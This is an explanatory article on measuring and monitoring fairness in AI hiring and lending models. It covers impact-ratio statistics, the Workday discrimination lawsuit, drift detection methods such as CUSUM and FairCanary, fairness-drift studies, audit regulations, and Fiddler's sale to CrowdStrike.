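Every added attribute makes the subgroups smaller. Two sexes, four racial groups and five age bands give 40 subgroups, so 800 applicants would leave an average of 20 in each. Suppose a model treats everyone alike and selects 40% of applicants. In a subgroup of 20 it would select eight people on average, but six or ten would not be unusual. Those two results give a ratio of 0.6, the same as in the race-and-sex example. Across all 40 subgroups, chance would typically lower the worst-case ratio to about 0.3. In subgroups of 200, chance would rarely produce selection rates as far apart as 30% and 50%.

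Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest statistical significance tests and rules of thumb for forming subgroups as future work. Their method also requires analysts to put ages into bands and assign each person to a single racial group, though some people belong to several. As it stands, the worst-case ratio is a good way to find subgroups that deserve a closer look, but a low value is weak evidence of bias until someone has checked how many people are in the subgroups it compares.

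### Who is responsible for the outcomes

A company that builds and runs its own model may have the records it needs to calculate these metrics, but employers often make hiring decisions using another company's software. Mobley v. Workday, a lawsuit in federal court in San Francisco, tests which of them is responsible. Workday sells software that employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI tools and was rejected every time.

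Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed the case to continue on disparate impact, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The court has also ruled that applicants can sue Workday as an agent of the employers. Strydom explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (2026) that this ruling covers what Workday's own AI does, but not screening on criteria that an employer chose. In June 2026 Lin let further claims proceed under California law and federal disability law, including one that the software can use employment gaps as a proxy for illness (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate.

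More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and refuse the plaintiffs' request for a wider class action. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored or screened most of those who joined. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. That is a reasonable objection to blaming the software for any one rejection, but only selection rates by group could show whether the software made a difference overall.

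Nobody in the case has produced those rates for age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't include it. The court had earlier refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belongs to the employers. Workday says it tests its products rigorously for harm to protected groups, but an employer's settings and recruiters also affect who gets a job. Following Gade's advice to compare groups would therefore require both Workday and its customers to cooperate. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

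## Monitoring fairness after deployment

A comparison of selection rates describes only the period it covers. Gade argues that conditions will change after that, and that most companies won't notice. He told Datacast that most teams develop and deploy their models, then "forget about them". A bank might build a good risk model and leave it alone for more than a year. During the pandemic, people lost jobs, interest rates changed, and companies had no feedback showing that their models were getting worse.

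Fiddler calls its remedy "model performance management", a feedback loop in which a company continuously measures and corrects a deployed model. Gade compares it to cruise control, which tracks the car's speed and adjusts on a hill, where a driver who held the pedal still would slow down. For a credit model, the measurements include applicants' incomes and loan amounts, the model's predictions, and business results such as whether borrowers pay their first instalment. People still decide what to fix, though Gade wants to automate as much of that work as possible.

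The speedometer comparison suits accuracy better than fairness. A lender may wait years to learn who repays and still has to choose a fairness metric and a target, whereas a driver has already chosen a speed and can see the current one immediately.

### Changed data and changed models

Data drift is a change in the data a model receives, compared with the data it was trained on. If a lender keeps the same model and cut-off score, a group's approval rate can change only if different people apply or the lender records their details differently. Retraining the model can also change the decision an identical applicant would get.

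The link between inputs and results can also change, which researchers call concept drift. In a recession, restaurant workers may default more often than their incomes and past payments would suggest. A fixed model will keep scoring them as before.

### What happened at Instacart

Gade's main example of drift is the grocery delivery company Instacart, which uses a model to predict whether a shop will have an item in stock. SiliconANGLE paraphrased him in 2021 as saying Instacart's predictions were "off 65 to 90%" during the pandemic, which would mean most were wrong. On Datacast, he said accuracy had fallen from 90% to 60%, and attributed the example to "Instacart or someone else".

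The second version is close to Instacart's own figures. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reported that accuracy fell from 93% to 61% after shoppers began stockpiling in mid-March, and had recovered to about 85% by June.

Instacart was still monitoring its model, and when accuracy fell, its engineers switched from several weeks of training data to at most ten days and updated the predictions every hour instead of every three hours. Instacart later wrote on its blog that it had also added adjustable cut-offs for different retailers, locations and product categories, so it could respond without retraining. This is a good example of a working feedback loop, in a business that learns whether an item was in stock as soon as someone goes to fetch it.

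The example also concerns only accuracy. Neither Gade nor Instacart compared groups of customers, and a model can become much less accurate for everyone without creating an accuracy gap between groups.

### How a gap can grow unseen

The reverse can also happen. In a made-up example, a lender receives 500 applications a week, 400 from group A and 100 from group B. Conditions change, and group B's approval rate falls:

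| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approval rate | 50% | 50% |
| Group B approval rate | 45% | 36% |
| Overall approval rate | 49% | 47.2% |
| Impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The impact ratio is now below the four-fifths threshold. A manager who watches only the overall rate sees a drop of 1.8 points, which is smaller than the usual week-to-week variation.

Tracking group B separately helps, but one week of data can't settle the question. The standard error, a measure of how far a sample's rate typically strays from the true one, is

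√(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points

The 9-point fall is less than two standard errors. Even if nothing had changed, group B's rate would be 36% or lower in about 4% of weeks. Four weeks of data would halve the standard error to 2.5 points, making a 9-point fall easy to distinguish from chance.

### False alarms and late outcomes

Suppose the lender sets an alarm for any week when the impact ratio is below 0.8. If the true ratio is still 0.90, random variation will set off the alarm about one week in six. Staff who investigate and repeatedly find nothing may start to ignore it. Averaging over four weeks cuts false alarms to about 3% of readings, but the lender may then take up to a month to discover a real problem.

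A better method adds up small shortfalls from week to week. If rₜ is group B's approval rate in week t, in percentage points, the lender keeps a running total

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (45 − rₜ) − 4.5)

and investigates when it exceeds 10. Subtracting 4.5 each week keeps ordinary variation from building up. With these settings, the lender would notice the fall to 36% after about three weeks on average and have a false alarm about once every four years. If it tracked 40 subgroups of this size, it would have one roughly every month.

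Statisticians call this method CUSUM. *KAISEN* (2026) applies it to fairness gaps in models that predict patients' risks and presents the work as an initial probe, well short of a validated tool.

The lender in the example tracks approvals because it knows them immediately. To check equal opportunity, it would need to know which applicants would repay. The models in the FinRegLab study predicted default within two years, so a lender using that definition would have to wait until the end of 2026 to check loans from late 2024. It would never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

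Approval rates are available sooner but are harder to interpret. Suppose the model approves 60% of the people in group B who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't. If a recession cuts the share who would repay from 70% to 52%, group B's approval rate falls from 45% to 36%, as in the table, yet applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval as before. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves more generally that equalised odds cannot drift for a fixed model if only the share of good outcomes within each group changes and people with a given outcome still look the same to the model. Other metrics can drift under those conditions. An alarm about approval rates is therefore a reason to investigate, and retraining may be the wrong response.

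### FairCanary

Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, propose a way to monitor fairness without waiting for outcomes. Avijit Ghosh and Aalok Shanbhag worked at Fiddler for most of the project, while Christo Wilson was at Northeastern University. Their metric, Quantile Demographic Disparity (QDD), compares the scores a model gives to two groups. An analyst ranks each group by score, divides it into equal bins, and calculates for each bin b

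QDD_b = mean score of group 1 in bin b − mean score of group 2 in bin b

Suppose a model predicts salaries for women and men. Its predictions average $60,000 for the lower-scoring half of each group, but in the upper half they average $90,000 for women and $110,000 for men. With women as group 1, QDD is zero in the lower bin and −$20,000 in the upper one. The analyst needs to know which group each person belongs to, but doesn't need a cut-off score or anyone's actual salary.

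FairCanary then finds the inputs behind the gap. Monitoring software often already calculates how much each input raised or lowered each prediction, using methods such as Shapley values. For each input, FairCanary takes the average contribution in one group and subtracts the average in the other. Because each person's contributions add up to their score minus a common baseline, these differences add up to QDD. Ghosh and colleagues say that reusing existing explanations makes the system ten times faster than earlier work, based on an analysis of the computing required rather than measured times.

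The researchers tested the method with a model that predicted the starting salaries of 20,000 simulated job seekers a day for three days. On the second day, they introduced a bug that recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as having only a first degree, which cut her predicted salary by $20,000. With everyone in a single bin, QDD went from $156 to −$8,677, and the explanations correctly attributed most of the disparity to education. On the third day, without the bug, QDD returned to normal.

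The drop is puzzlingly large. The researchers gave 20% of job seekers a postgraduate degree, so the bug should have lowered women's average by about $4,000, less than half the drop they reported. The paper does not explain the difference.

The researchers also checked whether older metrics would have raised an alarm. They counted everyone above a chosen salary as selected and tried three cut-offs:

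| Salary cut-off | Impact ratio, day one | Impact ratio, day two |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| $100,000 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| $200,000 | 1.03 | 0.66 |

Only the last figure is below 0.8. The difference between the two selection rates never reached the researchers' alarm level of 20 points.

This comparison unfairly favors QDD. The salary formula starts at $50,000, so almost everyone passes the lowest cut-off with or without the bug. At $100,000, the ratio fell from 1.02 to 0.85 overnight, far more than chance would produce with about 10,000 people of each sex. An alarm set to detect sudden changes would have caught that drop. The older metrics failed mainly because the researchers used fixed alarm levels for them, but they gave no such level for QDD.

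A bug that starts affecting one sex overnight is easier to find than gradual drift. But the test shows how monitoring can catch a broken data pipeline, one of the faults that Gade says a feedback loop should reveal. Testing before launch couldn't have found this bug, which didn't exist yet.

FairCanary can also correct scores automatically. It gives each person in the disadvantaged group the score of the person at the same rank in the other group, so the top-ranked woman gets the top-ranked man's score. Ghosh and colleagues consider this justified only if bias is known to exist, is the only rational explanation for the gap, and affects everyone in the disadvantaged group equally. Few companies could show all three. On the second day of the test, the correction would have raised the scores of women whom the bug hadn't affected, so repairing the education field would have been better. In the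 US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids adjusting employment test scores this way.

QDD also can't show whether a gap is justified. If the men among one month's applicants have more relevant experience than the women, their predicted salaries will be higher even if the model is accurate for both sexes. The researchers recommend using QDD alongside metrics that include real outcomes. They also acknowledge that users have to choose the number of bins and the sensitivity of the alarms, and that different explanation methods can attribute a gap to different inputs.

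### Does fairness drift in practice?

Researchers use the term fairness drift for gaps between groups that change after a model's launch. In the largest recent study, *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), Davis, Dorn and colleagues used records of 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then measured the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

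Some gaps grew, while others barely changed. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, but more so for Black patients. The readmission model had the largest overall decline, yet its racial gaps stayed stable. Whether a gap widened or narrowed could also depend on the metric. In the pneumonia model, the gap between women and men widened in accuracy but narrowed in calibration, which measures how well predicted risks match actual rates.

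Davis and colleagues also tested versions that they updated whenever overall calibration got worse. The updates returned the readmission model's accuracy gap between the sexes to near its original size, but didn't close the racial gap in the pneumonia model. In some cases they widened fairness gaps. Companies commonly retrain models in response to alarms about overall performance, but this may leave a fairness problem in place.

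*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), which is closer to Gade's subject, found small changes. The difference in approval rates between racial groups stayed between about 1 and 3 percentage points across the test years, and the largest shifts coincided with a simulated recession. Neither this study nor the medical one followed a model making real decisions.

In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied the live system that Cook County, Illinois, uses to value homes for property tax. The county revalues a third of its area each year, so each home's value largely stands for three years. The county has long given cheap homes high values relative to their sale prices, so their owners pay too much tax.

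In the southern suburbs, this unfairness shrank while the 2017 assessed values remained in force. In 2017, a home that sold for twice as much as another had an assessment-to-price ratio about 27% lower. By 2022, prices had nearly doubled in the cheapest neighbourhoods and risen by about a quarter in the most expensive, and the 27% difference had fallen to about 23%.

The county introduced a machine-learning model in Chicago in 2021 that removed about half of the bias against cheap homes there. In the northern suburbs, where the old values were already fairly accurate, the bias changed little. When the county began using the model in the southern suburbs in 2023, prices had just stopped rising in the neighbourhoods where they had risen fastest, so the new values there were too high, and the model produced no detectable gain in fairness.

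These results support Gade's claim that one test isn't enough, but not the assumption that models generally become less fair with time. They also show that monitoring only a model's inputs and predictions can miss growing unfairness. In Cook County, the assessed values didn't change between revaluations, so monitoring them wouldn't have revealed the drift. Liu could measure it because homes kept selling at public prices. A lender has no comparable data on the applicants it refuses. None of the three studies tested whether companies that buy monitoring software treat people more fairly.

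### Yearly audits and monitoring duties

The law mostly relies on scheduled checks, such as the independent bias audit that New York City requires every year for hiring tools.

A yearly audit can miss a large change. In the lending example, suppose group B's approval rate falls from 45% to 36% halfway through the year. Its average for the year is 40.5%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.81, so the lender passes a four-fifths test even though its ratio was 0.72 for six months. If the rate instead falls a month after the audit, the lender will approve about 400 fewer people from group B before the next audit. But an outside auditor has less reason than the lender to overlook a problem, and a company that buys continuous monitoring decides what to measure and whether anyone else sees the results. A company could reasonably use both yearly audits and continuous monitoring.

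Colorado planned to require assessments when a company deployed a system, every year afterwards, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. A law signed on 14 May 2026 replaced that plan before companies had to follow it. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will instead require notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and human review.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to Gade's proposal. Providers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring and recruitment tools, must collect performance data throughout a system's life. But the act doesn't specify what result should trigger a review, and it requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification, so a fixed model that receives different applicants wouldn't need one. An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital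 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Liu argues that audits should happen when the market changes instead of on a fixed schedule. A lender, for example, could run an audit whenever unemployment rises much faster in one group than another, as well as once a year.

In a 2022 post on AI regulation, Gade presented model performance management as the way to comply with coming rules, particularly the EU's Digital Services Act. He predicted that the act could take effect as early as January 2024. He wrote that most in-house monitoring systems could not meet its requirements, while Fiddler's product would provide "everything you need to comply", but gave no evidence for either claim. He also promised that Fiddler could "detect and resolve deep-rooted biases", without mentioning alarm levels, sample sizes or the delay before outcomes are known. Gade later hosted Fiddler AI's *What the EU AI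 Act Really Means with Kevin Schawinski*, a discussion of the EU AI Act, which is the more relevant law.

### From lending models to AI agents

In public, Gade has since focused more on language models and agents. Datacast published its interview more than a year after recording it. By then Fiddler had launched tools for generative AI, and in the notes the host directed listeners to Gade's newer writing on running language models.

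Otto (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* that CrowdStrike is buying Fiddler for this newer business and expects to pay mostly in cash. It plans to rename the product Falcon Observe and expects to complete the purchase in its fiscal fourth quarter, which ends on 31 January 2027. The software tests agents before launch, traces their decisions, and flags invented answers and changes in behaviour. It also blocks malicious prompts and harmful output, adding less than 80 milliseconds to each request, according to Deutscher. In mid-November the chipmaker AMD announced that it would pair its AI computing products with Fiddler's monitoring software, according to EconoTimes.

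In his statement on the sale, Gade said that companies need to understand what their agents do, "intervene when they go off course, and explain why". This resembles his earlier argument about black-box models, but he was talking about security and control and didn't mention fairness between groups.

Security monitoring and fairness monitoring detect different problems. A security tool can block a harmful action by examining that action alone. But an agent that screens job applications could obey every security rule and give a plausible reason for each rejection while still rejecting qualified women more often than qualified men.
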